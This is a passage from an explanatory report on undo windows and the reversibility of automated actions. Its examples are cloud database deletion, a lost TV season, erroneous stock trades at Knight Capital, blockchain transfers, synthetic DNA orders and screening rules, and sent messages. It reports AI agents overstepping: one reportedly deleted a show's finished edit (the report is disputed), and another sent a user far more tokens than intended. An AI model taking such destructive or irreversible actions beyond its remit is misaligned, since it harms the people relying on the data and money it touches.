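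The location of the dump matters as much as its age. In the guide's example, the dumps go in a storage bucket inside the same Railway project, though the guide also allows for a store outside Railway. An agent with an account-wide token might be able to reach both the bucket and the volume. Storing the dumps with another provider, under credentials the agent lacks, removes that risk. Crane similarly writes that real backups belong in "a different blast radius" from the data.

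A copy is also useless if nobody can restore it. Railway recommends practicing a restore into a scratch database and recording how long it took and how old the copy was. From these two figures, the company can estimate how long it would be out of service and how much recent work it would lose.

### The lost season of The Challenge

Sweden's TV4 had scheduled a new season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* for 22 November 2026. In October, the finished edit disappeared from a server belonging to the production company, Mastiff, and the premiere moved to 2027. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that several hundred days of work were lost and that several hundred people would have to help redo it.

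Whether AI was involved is in dispute. Aftonbladet's unnamed sources said that Mastiff had let an AI agent into the server and that the agent deleted the season. TV4's explanation changed during the day, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. The channel first blamed a technical fault, then its programme director denied that an AI agent had acted independently, and later TV4 announced that its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes that nobody has reported what the agent's job on the server was. The case is therefore poor evidence about AI agents but useful evidence about backups, since the programme director herself said that Mastiff's had failed.

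At PocketOS, the customer thought the backups were gone, but the provider had a copy. Mastiff had a backup system but discovered that it didn't work only after the edit was lost. The raw footage survived, so the editors can compensate by making a new edit of the season, which will take nearly as much work as the original. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* draws the lesson that a working recovery system can turn such a loss into a minor disruption.

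### Restoring a database that people are still using

PocketOS resumed service on a three-month-old copy of its database before Railway recovered the newer data. The recovered database would have lacked anything customers entered after service resumed, so replacing the old copy with it would have erased those entries.

Waghmare and Sufi tested the problem in SQLite, a small database program. They had an agent's tool create a table, then undid this by deleting the table. With a plain table, the database's structure and contents returned to their earlier state. When the new table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite left behind an empty internal table that it uses to keep count. The leftover table is harmless, but it means the undo did not restore the database exactly.

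In another version of the test, a second writer added a row to the new table before the undo. The undo dropped the table and erased that row in both test databases. The databases then looked exactly as they had before the agent acted, so a check comparing the two states would have reported a perfect recovery. When the researchers added a guard against later changes, the undo did not run, so both the row and the unwanted table remained.

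They also tested changes to existing rows. A rollback could not undo these updates, so reversing one required the old value. Suppose an agent mistakenly raises a car's daily rate from $40 to $45. If the system saved the $40 beforehand, it can run an instruction that sets the car's rate to $40 only if it is still $45. If a colleague has since raised the rate to $50, the instruction changes nothing.

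Conditional updates of this kind worked as intended in all the tests. They restored the old value when nobody else had written to the database or when a later edit had changed a different row, and did nothing when a later edit had changed the same row. As in the file tests, the edits came one after another, but in a busy production database a colleague's edit can arrive between the check and the undo.

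Railway's point-in-time recovery also allows selective repair. It creates a second database beside the live one, so staff can inspect the old data and copy back only the rows they need. This takes longer than replacing the whole volume, and someone has to decide which version of each conflicting row is right.

### The six questions for a cloud volume

| Question | Railway's API in April 2026 | Railway's soft delete since then |
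|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the prior state? | Railway, in copies the customer could not see | Railway, as a frozen volume, plus any dump the customer stores elsewhere |
| Who has undo authority? | Railway alone | Workspace administrators, through an emailed link, and possibly the API's user |
| How long is the undo window? | None that a customer could rely on | 48 hours for a deletion, apparently none for a wipe |
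| How long is detection? | Within ten minutes at PocketOS, because the service stopped working | Minutes for a volume in use, possibly more than 48 hours for an archive |
| What does undoing cost? | 30 minutes of Railway's work, after two days of waiting and rebuilding records by hand | Following a link, plus merging anything entered into a stopgap copy |
| What residue remains? | Rental customers turned up to companies that had no record of them | The interruption until someone restores the volume, or all the data if nobody does so in time |

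## A market order that is filled

Railway could return PocketOS's data because it still had a copy and nobody else had a claim to it. When an automated pipeline buys the wrong shares, the seller has a claim to the buyer's money. The buyer can compensate by selling the shares at whatever price the market then offers, but cancelling the original trade takes either the seller's agreement or a ruling by an exchange or regulator, and such rulings are rare.

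### From order to settlement

An exchange keeps an *order book* for each company's shares, which lists the prices people are offering to buy and sell at. A *limit order* sets the worst price its sender will accept. If nobody offers that price, the order *rests* in the book, and the sender can cancel it. A *market order* has no price limit and trades immediately with the best offers in the book. In a heavily traded share this takes a fraction of a second, so a market order has almost no undo window.

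The exchange *fills* an order by matching it with one from the other side, which creates a binding contract between the buyer and seller. At *settlement*, the seller delivers the shares and the buyer pays. For US shares this normally happens one business day after the fill, but neither party can back out in the meantime.

A request to cancel can also arrive too late. If a pipeline orders 1,000 shares and the exchange fills 400 before the request arrives, the cancellation stops the other 600 and the company owns the 400.

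Suppose a pipeline buys 1,000 shares of the wrong company at $40. If its owner notices two hours later and the price has fallen to $39.20, selling the shares loses $800 plus fees. If the price has risen to $40.50, selling them earns $500 before fees. If the pipeline bought 1,000 shares when it should have sold 1,000, the owner has to sell 2,000 to correct the mistake.

On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, a small order in a heavily traded share is roughly R2 (compensable), since the owner can offset it at a modest cost within seconds of noticing. A very large order may not qualify, because selling a large holding quickly pushes the price down, and nobody can say beforehand what the correction will cost.

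### When an exchange cancels a trade

US exchanges can cancel a fill as *clearly erroneous*. Each exchange has a rule for trades on its own system, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, has a similar rule for off-exchange trades. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, supervises the exchanges and FINRA.

Between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m. in New York, a national plan called Limit Up-Limit Down keeps trading in most shares within a band around the recent price. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* allows review of a fill in those hours only under listed exceptions. These include shares outside the plan, fills made while no band was available, fills made during an official trading halt, and some cases in which the reference price was wrong. FINRA (2022) proposed this restriction when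 it made a trial version of the rule permanent.

For shares outside the plan, and for all trading outside normal hours, officials compare the fill with a *reference price*, usually the last sale before it. They can cancel the fill if the gap reaches these thresholds:

| Reference price or event | Normal hours, shares outside the plan | Outside normal hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
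| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

The thresholds concern price alone, so an owner whose pipeline buys the wrong company's stock, or 10,000 shares instead of 100, will generally have no case if the pipeline paid close to the market price.

NYSE's *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC*, in the version the exchange filed in 2022, give a member 30 minutes from the fill to request a review that could undo the trade. The limit can extend to 60 minutes for orders that another exchange passed on, or for prices more than three times the threshold away from the reference price. An official generally decides within 30 minutes of the request, and no later than the start of normal trading the next day. Either party then has 30 minutes to appeal to a panel, and an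 unsuccessful appeal costs $500.

Officials can also act without a request. FINRA has a separate power over trades made over several days on the same badly wrong information about a security, such as a misreading of the terms on which a company issued it. FINRA can void all of these trades that have not yet settled.

The two parties can also agree to cancel the trade. Nikolova (2026), in *Cboe to launch self-service Mutual Adjust/Bust tool in Customer Web Portal*, reports that the exchange operator Cboe planned to offer a tool for adjusting or cancelling options trades this way from 28 September 2026.

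### Which fills would stand

Suppose that at 7:40 a.m., before normal trading, a pipeline orders 3,000 shares of the wrong company on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) with a limit of $46. The last sale was at $40, which the exchange uses as the reference price for the whole order. The threshold is 10%, so any fill at $44 or more qualifies for cancellation. The last column shows the result for the same fills at 11 a.m. in a share outside the price-band plan, where the threshold is 5%, or $42.

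| Fill | Above $40 | 7:40 a.m. | 11 a.m., share outside the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shares at $40.50 | 1.25% | Stands | Stands |
| 1,000 shares at $43 | 7.5% | Stands | Cancelled |
| 600 shares at $44 | 10% | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| 400 shares at $46 | 15% | Cancelled | Cancelled |

If the price falls back to $40 and the owner sells the 2,000 shares from the early-morning fills that stood, the mistake costs $3,500. Without the cancellations, the mistake would have cost $8,300. An ordinary share traded at 11 a.m. would have a price band, which might have prevented the most expensive fills, but any fill inside the band would stand.

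The owner gets this relief only by asking before 8:10. If nobody looks at the account until 8:30, the loss is $8,300 unless an official happens to step in.

Cancelling also costs other people money. Suppose a dealer sold the pipeline the 600 shares at $44 without owning them, then bought 600 at $41 to deliver, for a profit of $1,800. After the cancellation, the dealer has 600 unwanted shares that cost $41 each and are worth $40, a loss of $600. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz had this difficulty in mind when they proposed leaving dependent transactions in place.

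Longer trading hours may make the deadline harder to meet. According to the Federal Register (2026), in April the SEC approved Nasdaq's plan to trade shares 23 hours a day, five days a week, and Nasdaq's clearly erroneous rules will cover the new night session. In August, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) added temporary price bands for overnight trading. A company whose pipeline trades at 3 a.m. needs someone awake, or an alarm that wakes someone, to meet a 30-minute deadline.

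### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The brokerage Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares in 2012. On 1 August that year, its software sent millions of mistaken orders. The trading was automated but did not involve AI. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how it happened.

Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In late July, it installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused an on-off setting that had activated a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, that setting still activated the old function. The function no longer received the count of shares already bought or sold, so it kept sending smaller orders after the customer's order was filled.

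The program turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million fills in about 45 minutes, or nearly 19,000 per order. The fills covered 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

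Knight lost about $10 million a minute, the figure with which Popper (2012) opened his New York Times report the next day. This average is based on the final loss, which includes what Knight lost in getting rid of the shares, so the cost of undoing the trades should not be counted again. If the loss had grown evenly, disconnecting the program after ten minutes would have limited it to about $100 million.

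Knight could have noticed the problem sooner. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the disabled function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large holdings building up in one account. Knight therefore detected the problem quickly compared with the earlier cases, but took most of an hour to stop the harm.

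Technicians looked for the cause while the program kept trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers also still held the old function, so further customer orders activated it there. Like the online shop's revert, the rollback restored earlier code in circumstances where it did harm.

Knight then compensated by trading out of the whole position, according to a company statement in The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012). The first estimate of the loss was $440 million, and Wagner's *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012) gives a later figure of $461.1 million. The later figure is about 7% of the combined value of the shares Knight had to sell or buy back, although anyone can normally carry out this kind of compensation for a small fee.

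Wagner reports a further $143 million charge for damage to Knight's brand and competitive position. Knight Capital Group (2012) told investors that customers and trading partners had lost confidence in it, and that the resulting cash shortage threatened its survival. It raised $400 million by issuing stock convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares, or about $1.50 per share.

### Why so few trades were cancelled

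NYSE found irregular trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). Those six are about 4% of the 154 stocks the SEC counted. Even in those six, most fills could stand. A trader notice quoted by NPR (2012) limited the cancellations to trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 a.m. at prices at least 30% away from that day's opening price.

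Wizzard Software was one of the six. Wagner reports that its shares closed at $3.50 the night before, then rose above $14. NYSE cancelled trades at $4.68 or more, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading on New York Stock Exchange*. That threshold implies an opening price of about $3.60. A sale to Knight at $14 was therefore cancelled, but one at $4.60, nearly 28% above the opening price, would have stood.

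The SEC had tightened the rules after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, because it wanted traders to know in advance which trades would stand. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chair, said in Financial Planning's *Schapiro* that there was "not a good reason to socialize the losses" from Knight's mistake through the market. Each cancellation would have moved part of the loss from Knight to someone who had traded with it in good faith.

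Knight's orders also affected the prices those other traders got, making some worse and some better. The SEC found that in 37 stocks, Knight's fills made up more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%. To undo this, an exchange would have had to estimate what every price should have been.

A firm in Knight's position could expect even less relief today. NYSE's exceptions for normal hours do not cover a fault in the broker's software. They do cover a fault in the exchange's own systems, but only for fills outside the price bands. FINRA accepts a broker's genuine technical fault as grounds for cancelling off-exchange trades, but again only for fills outside the bands. The bands should prevent some of the extreme prices at which NYSE cancelled trades in 2012, but they would not help a firm that built up billions of dollars of unwanted shares at prices inside them.

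Cryptocurrency exchanges can be even stricter. Smith (2026) reports in *Kraken to Honor BTC/CAD Trades After 70% Price Dislocation* that Kraken let trades stand after bitcoin fell to C$24,250 on its Canadian-dollar market in November 2026, far below the price elsewhere. A gap of that size would exceed every threshold in FINRA's table.

### A transfer that nobody can cancel

Kraken keeps its customers' trading balances in its own records, so it could presumably have corrected them. No company has the routine power to change an entry in a *blockchain*, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. The sender signs each transfer with a secret key. The computers check the signature and the balance, but not whether the amount makes sense, and add the transfer to a batch called a *block*. Each block includes a fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old transfer would change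 every later block, as with commits in Git.

The network treats the transfer as final after anywhere from seconds to many minutes, depending on the blockchain. Some companies that issue tokens tied to the dollar can freeze them in a recipient's account, but most tokens have no such issuer.

An AI agent called Lobstar Wilde made a transfer of this kind on 22 February 2026. According to ForkLog (2026), the OpenAI employee Nick Pash had built it and given it a cryptocurrency wallet two days earlier. A user of the social network X asked it for money, and it sent him all its LOBSTAR tokens.

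Accounts of the amounts conflict. In a post reproduced by ForkLog, the agent said it had tried to send four dollars and instead sent a quarter of a million. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, also gives about $250,000 and says this was 1,000 times the intended number of tokens, which would make the intended gift about $250. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) values the tokens at about $442,000 and says the user had asked for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. It says the error was probably caused by a mix-up over decimals.

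Whale Alert also reports that the recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000. After that, even a willing recipient would have had to buy replacements to return the full amount. The token's price later rose by about 32%, possibly helped by the publicity, so the headline figures don't reliably measure what the agent's owner lost. The case is better evidence of who had undo authority, since only the recipient could send the tokens back, just as Gray would have had to ask for his dollar back.

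### How Ethereum reversed a theft

In a 2016 case that did not involve AI, people worked together to undo a transfer, with great effort. Investors had put about 12 million ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into a fund called The DAO, which had no managers and ran on a program stored on the blockchain. The program paid out money before reducing the recipient's balance, so someone could request the same money again before the first request finished. On 17 June, an attacker used this flaw to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million.

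The fund's own program kept the attacker from withdrawing the stolen ether for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to undo the theft. Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the network's software with a one-time exception that, at a chosen block on 20 July, moved the ether from the fund and its offshoots into a refund program, where investors could claim it. The developers did not rewind the ledger, so unrelated transfers made since the theft remained valid.

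The developers could not impose the exception they wrote. It took effect because most of the people running the network's computers installed the new version. An informal vote had favored the change by a wide margin, but the voters held only a small share of all ether. Opponents argued that a ledger was worth little if a majority could rewrite it, and some of them kept running the old software. Their ledger survives as Ethereum Classic, a separate currency on which the theft was never reversed.

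The decision did not make such exceptions routine. In November 2017, a user accidentally destroyed a shared program on which several hundred Ethereum wallets depended, locking up about 514,000 ether, then worth around $150 million. Developers proposed another exception to release the ether, but the network never adopted it. The loss was larger in dollars than the DAO theft, and no thief would have profited if it was left in place.

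### The six questions for a trade

| Question | A filled share order | A blockchain transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the prior state? | The exchange and the brokers have records, but the shares and money belong to new owners | The public ledger shows every earlier balance, but nobody can simply restore one |
| Who has undo authority? | The exchange or FINRA for a clearly erroneous price, otherwise buyer and seller together | The recipient, or most of the people who run the network |
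| How long is the undo window? | Until the fill for a cancellation by the sender, then usually 30 minutes to request a review | Seconds to minutes before the transfer is final, then as long as the recipient has the money and is willing |
| How long is detection? | Minutes at Knight, but possibly hours for trades made overnight | Seconds if someone is watching the account |
| What does undoing cost? | Fees and any change in price, about 7% of the unwanted positions at Knight | Whatever the recipient asks, or weeks of work and a split network for the DAO |
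| What residue remains? | Prices that other people paid because of the mistake, and lost confidence in the firm | The whole amount, if the recipient keeps it |

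## A DNA order that is made and shipped

A mistaken order for synthetic DNA creates new material that is shipped to a laboratory, whereas a mistaken trade moves money and shares that already exist. Cancelling the order before the supplier makes the DNA prevents any effect. Once the DNA is made, someone has to find and destroy it, and if it has become part of something that reproduces, there may be far more of it than was ordered.

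### What the customer orders

DNA is a long molecule built from four chemical units called *nucleotides*, usually written A, C, G and T. Their sequence carries the instructions that cells use to make proteins. A machine can build *synthetic* DNA in any sequence the customer chooses, without copying it from a living thing. According to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), scientists have made DNA this way for decades and can now assemble whole genes and even complete genomes of bacteria and viruses.

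A DNA order consists mainly of a text file with the sequence, plus a quantity, a delivery address and a means of payment. Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* describes buying a gene over the internet as quite straightforward. An automated pipeline could place an order by having a language model write the sequence and a program check that it contains only the letters A, C, G and T. That check wouldn't show whether the sequence is the gene the laboratory needs.

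Some laboratories also own a *benchtop synthesizer*, a machine that makes DNA on site. It can turn a mistaken order into physical DNA without a supplier or courier.

### What cancelling achieves at each stage

| Stage | What exists | Who can stop it | What stopping achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design file | Text | The customer | Prevents everything |
| Order | A request at the supplier | The customer or the supplier | Prevents the DNA, though perhaps not the charge |
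| Screening | A request that the supplier is checking | The supplier | The same |
| Synthesis | Unfinished DNA | The supplier | The supplier can discard the material but not recover the work |
| Shipping | A vial in transit | The supplier or courier, if they can still intercept it | Keeps the vial out of the laboratory; otherwise the recipient can destroy it |
| Laboratory use | DNA in an experiment | Laboratory staff and their institution | Depends on whether the DNA is now in something that reproduces |

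Each supplier sets its own refund terms, so a customer who cancels an order before the DNA is made may still owe the full price. This affects the customer's budget but not safety.

Suppose a pipeline orders a harmless $150 gene from an outdated design file. If a researcher notices before synthesis starts, no DNA exists and the most the laboratory can lose is $150. If she notices when the vial arrives, she can throw it away and order the right gene, which adds about a week. If she notices after a month of puzzling results, the laboratory has lost a month of work.

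This order is hard to place on Waghmare and Sufi's scale. The loss is small and bounded, which suggests R2 (compensable), but R3 (hard to recover) includes changes to physical state. A strict reader would therefore require approval for the order, even though anyone in the laboratory could safely destroy the vial.

### When the material can reproduce

DNA in a tube cannot copy itself, so a short, inert fragment stays at the quantity the supplier shipped, and destroying the vial destroys all of it.

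Researchers often put synthetic DNA into bacteria, which copy it along with their own. Under good conditions, some laboratory bacteria divide about every 20 minutes. One such cell could have more than a billion descendants after ten hours, or 30 divisions, if its nutrients lasted. Limiting the size of a DNA order therefore doesn't limit how much of the DNA results.

Reproduction alone does not make the action irreversible, because laboratory staff can sterilize a closed flask whether it holds a thousand cells or a billion. The flask and the laboratory's safety procedures now limit the blast radius, and the action can no longer be undone once living material escapes them.

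An infection that spreads between people shows how quickly the harm can then grow. If each case causes *R* others on average, the total after *n* rounds of infection is:

1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ

If R is 2, ten rounds of infection produce 2,047 cases and nine produce 1,023. If R is one half, the total never reaches two, however long the infection goes unnoticed. At Knight Capital, each extra minute cost roughly the same amount of money, but each extra round of infection adds more cases than all the earlier rounds together, as long as R stays at 2 or above.

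Canadian researchers revealed in 2017 that they had rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus for $100,000 using mail-order DNA, according to a podcast transcript published by Podchaser. They did this deliberately and without AI. The DNA they bought could not reproduce until they had built it into a virus.

Once something harmful is spreading, the remaining measures can only compensate for the harm. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University whom 王 quotes, calls DNA screening only one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital emergency preparations. These would reduce the harm from any outbreak, including a natural one.

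### Screening before synthesis

A supplier *screens* an order by checking the sequence for links to dangerous organisms or toxins and checking who the customer is. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, describes the steps in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. If the sequence raises a concern, the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. The company holds back the real action until the checks are done, much as Gray's cash dispenser did.

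Software does most of this work. In an interview with KPBS (2019), Gronvall said that when an order comes close to matching a dangerous sequence, a highly paid employee has to work out who is ordering it and whether they are allowed to. So someone at the supplier may check an order that no one at the customer has read.

The person screening the order looks for danger, not for the customer's mistakes. An order for the wrong harmless gene will normally pass, just as a purchase of the wrong company's shares at the market price will normally stand. Screening does give the customer more time to cancel, but this helps only if someone checks the order in that time. A laboratory could arrange its own check by holding its pipeline's orders until the next morning and emailing the list to a researcher.

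*New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) calls suppliers the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists. Later measures, such as reporting an order or keeping a record of it, can help investigators find the material but cannot prevent its manufacture.

### The rules in late 2026

Screening began as a voluntary practice. Suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol, which they updated in 2017. The protocol covers checking sequences and customers, keeping records and flagging suspicious orders to authorities, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Gammack calls it useful but "largely an honor system", because a company that skips the checks may win the order.

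The US government first issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). In April 2024, a White House framework required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that screened. According to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), suppliers were to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides but could choose their own software, and the requirements were due to change on 13 October 2026.

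An executive order of 5 May 2025 gave federal agencies 90 days to revise or replace this framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, still could not determine whether the White House had finished the work, according to Legis1. Under the old schedule, from 13 October suppliers had to flag sequences based on what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Eleven days before that date, Ram wrote that the promised guidance had not appeared.

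The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, describes it in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. It takes full effect in October 2027 and differs from the 2024 framework in several ways:

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the screening | Mainly the supplier itself | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards and tests the screening services |
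| Who reports suspicious orders | The supplier | The screening service as well, directly to authorities such as the FBI |
| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use |

The new policy applies to orders of 50 nucleotides or more. Suppliers must verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The rule for benchtop machines changes reversibility the most, because it adds an outside check before synthesis where there may have been none.

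The policy binds only recipients of federal research money, so a privately funded company or an individual can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. NTI points out that a future administration could also revise the policy, and that NIST's duties depend on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University, whom 王 quotes, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money in time.

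A federal law covering every supplier would remove the first of these limits, but Congress had not passed one by 12 November. Senator Tom Cotton's Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening of both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has a similar bill. HEAL Security reports that the heads of the major AI laboratories supported an open letter asking Congress for mandatory screening.

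Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that US rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers.

A separate federal policy, dated 20 July 2026, covers laboratory work with biological material. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* reports that it bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes work likely to make a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible. Institutions must assess all their life sciences research for such risks, even research not suspected of posing them, and name a responsible official. This adds a check after the DNA is delivered, but it applies to research projects, not individual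 orders or experiments.

### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have connected a language model to an automated laboratory in Boston. They wanted to make proteins more cheaply by *cell-free protein synthesis*, which uses the contents of broken-open cells instead of living ones. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how the system worked in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

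GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells, typically testing 78 mixtures four times each. A program checked each design against fixed rules, including those for layout, controls and permitted volumes. Ginkgo's software then turned the design into instructions for robots, which combined the ingredients, kept the plates at the right temperature and measured how much protein formed. The results went back to GPT-5, which designed the next batch.

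After six rounds over six months, the best mixture produced protein at $422 a gram, 40% below the previous best published result of $698. Smith and colleagues report 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures, while OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures.

People could stop the work at several points:

- **Before a run**, the program could reject a design. It tested whether the design was properly specified and whether the robots could carry it out, so a valid but useless mixture could still use up chemicals.
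- **At loading**, Ginkgo's staff prepared the ingredients and put them on the machines. This was most of the human work in the experiments, and no plate could run without it.
- **At purchasing**, the team decided what to buy. GPT-5 suggested so many new ingredients that the researchers asked it to rank them, then bought the ones that were commercially available.
- **Between rounds**, the researchers could change the method. Early measurements of identical mixtures varied by more than 40% on some plates, so the team altered several ingredients and tested them by hand. They also chose a new version of the DNA that the reactions used.

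The step from design to robot was nearly automated, but a person decided on the purchases, so the published work is not an example of an AI system ordering DNA. OpenAI also acknowledges that the system needed human oversight for improving the method and handling the ingredients.

The blast radius was small. Each reaction was 20 microliters, so even 480 full plates would hold only about three liters. The method did not involve growing living cells, and staff could discard a bad plate. The improved mixture did leave the laboratory, but through a human decision. Ginkgo Bioworks announced that it was selling the mixture in its online store.

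If GPT-5 had placed its own orders, there would no longer have been a person deciding what to buy. The supplier's screening would then have been the main check on DNA before a new substance existed, and other ingredients might have had no equivalent check.

### Harm on record and harm that people fear

None of the works named here documents a harmful DNA order by an automated AI pipeline. The known failures with biological material involve people and ordinary procedures. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that the US Defense Department shipped live anthrax bacteria for years to laboratories in several states and other countries. The mistake could go on for so long partly because live and dead samples can look the same to the person who opens the parcel. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons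 with AI* cites a history of laboratory leaks in the medical journal BMJ, which concludes that they are "not uncommon".

The fear is that AI will help someone design or build a dangerous organism. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND analyzed a 2025 study in which novices used language models for laboratory work. The models often gave them wrong advice. That is some evidence against the fear, but the study covers only novices using older models, not automated laboratories, where robots do the handling.

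The lack of a recorded case is weak reassurance, because few AI systems may yet have been able to order DNA. The argument for having a human decide on such orders rests on how much harm could result, not on how often it has happened.

### The six questions for a DNA order

| Question | An inert fragment | Something that can reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the prior state? | Nobody needs to, since destroying the vial removes the material | Nobody can, once it has spread |
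| Who has undo authority? | The supplier until it ships the vial, then whoever holds it | The laboratory while the material is contained; afterwards health authorities can only limit the spread |
| How long is the undo window? | Until synthesis to prevent the DNA; after that, as long as someone knows where the vial is | Until the material escapes containment |
| How long is detection? | Before synthesis if screening flags the order; possibly weeks for a harmless mistake | Possibly years, as with the anthrax shipments |
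| What does undoing cost? | The price of the order and a delay | Little for a sealed flask, but an outbreak response after an escape |
| What residue remains? | Lost time and money | Possibly illness and death, on a scale unrelated to the size of the order |

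## A message that is sent

Sending a message can't be undone once someone has read it. Even if the sender can delete every stored copy, the reader will still know what was in it. By contrast, a laboratory that orders the wrong DNA can usually destroy the vial.

### Delay, deletion and correction

When an automated pipeline sends an email, its mail service passes a copy to the recipient's mail service. The sender has no control over that copy, so deleting the sender's own copy does not remove it. In Slack, a workplace chat program, everyone in a channel views the same stored message, so deleting it removes it for all of them. Some may already have read it or seen its first line in a phone alert.

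| Remedy | When it helps | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed sending | Before the message leaves | Nothing is left to change if someone cancels in time |
| Deleting the stored copy | After delivery, for people who have not read it | What earlier readers know |
| Correction or apology | After someone has read it | What readers did before the correction arrived |

Delayed sending applies Gray's method for the cash dispenser to mail. Gmail's "undo send" holds each message for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, depending on the user's settings, and the user can cancel it before it goes out. Thirty seconds may be enough for a person who spots a wrong address just after clicking send, but it's rarely enough for a pipeline that nobody is watching. A company could hold its pipeline's outgoing mail for an hour and show the list to an employee, although password resets and fraud warnings couldn't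 wait that long.

Once a message is delivered, the better remedy depends on what was wrong with it. Suppose a pipeline wrongly tells 40 drivers on Slack that the depot closes at noon, and someone deletes the message after 25 have read it. The other 15 never see the mistake. The 25 still believe the depot closes at noon and can no longer find the message to check it, so they need a correction. If the message had instead revealed a colleague's illness, a correction would be useless because the message was true, but deleting it would at least keep the news from the other 15.

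### Whether deleting a Slack message undoes it

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose that people check the results of an AI system's actions instead of approving each action beforehand. This approach depends on being able to undo mistakes, and the paper's example is deleting a Slack message that the system sent. Waghmare and Sufi would put the same message in R4 (irreversible) if it were addressed to outsiders.

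Patil and colleagues measure whether a second command can reverse the first one's effect on the service. Deleting a sent message passes that test because the channel then looks as it did before. Waghmare and Sufi apply their classes to the consequences of an action as well as to "the visible artifact left after execution", and those consequences include what the reader has learned from the message.

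Patil and colleagues don't extend their claim to email. They write that sending an email "isn't really reversible", and their running example of a serious mistake is an assistant that sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. But someone who reads a sensitive message on Slack learns just as much as someone who reads it in an email. The difference is how much control the sender has over the stored copy.

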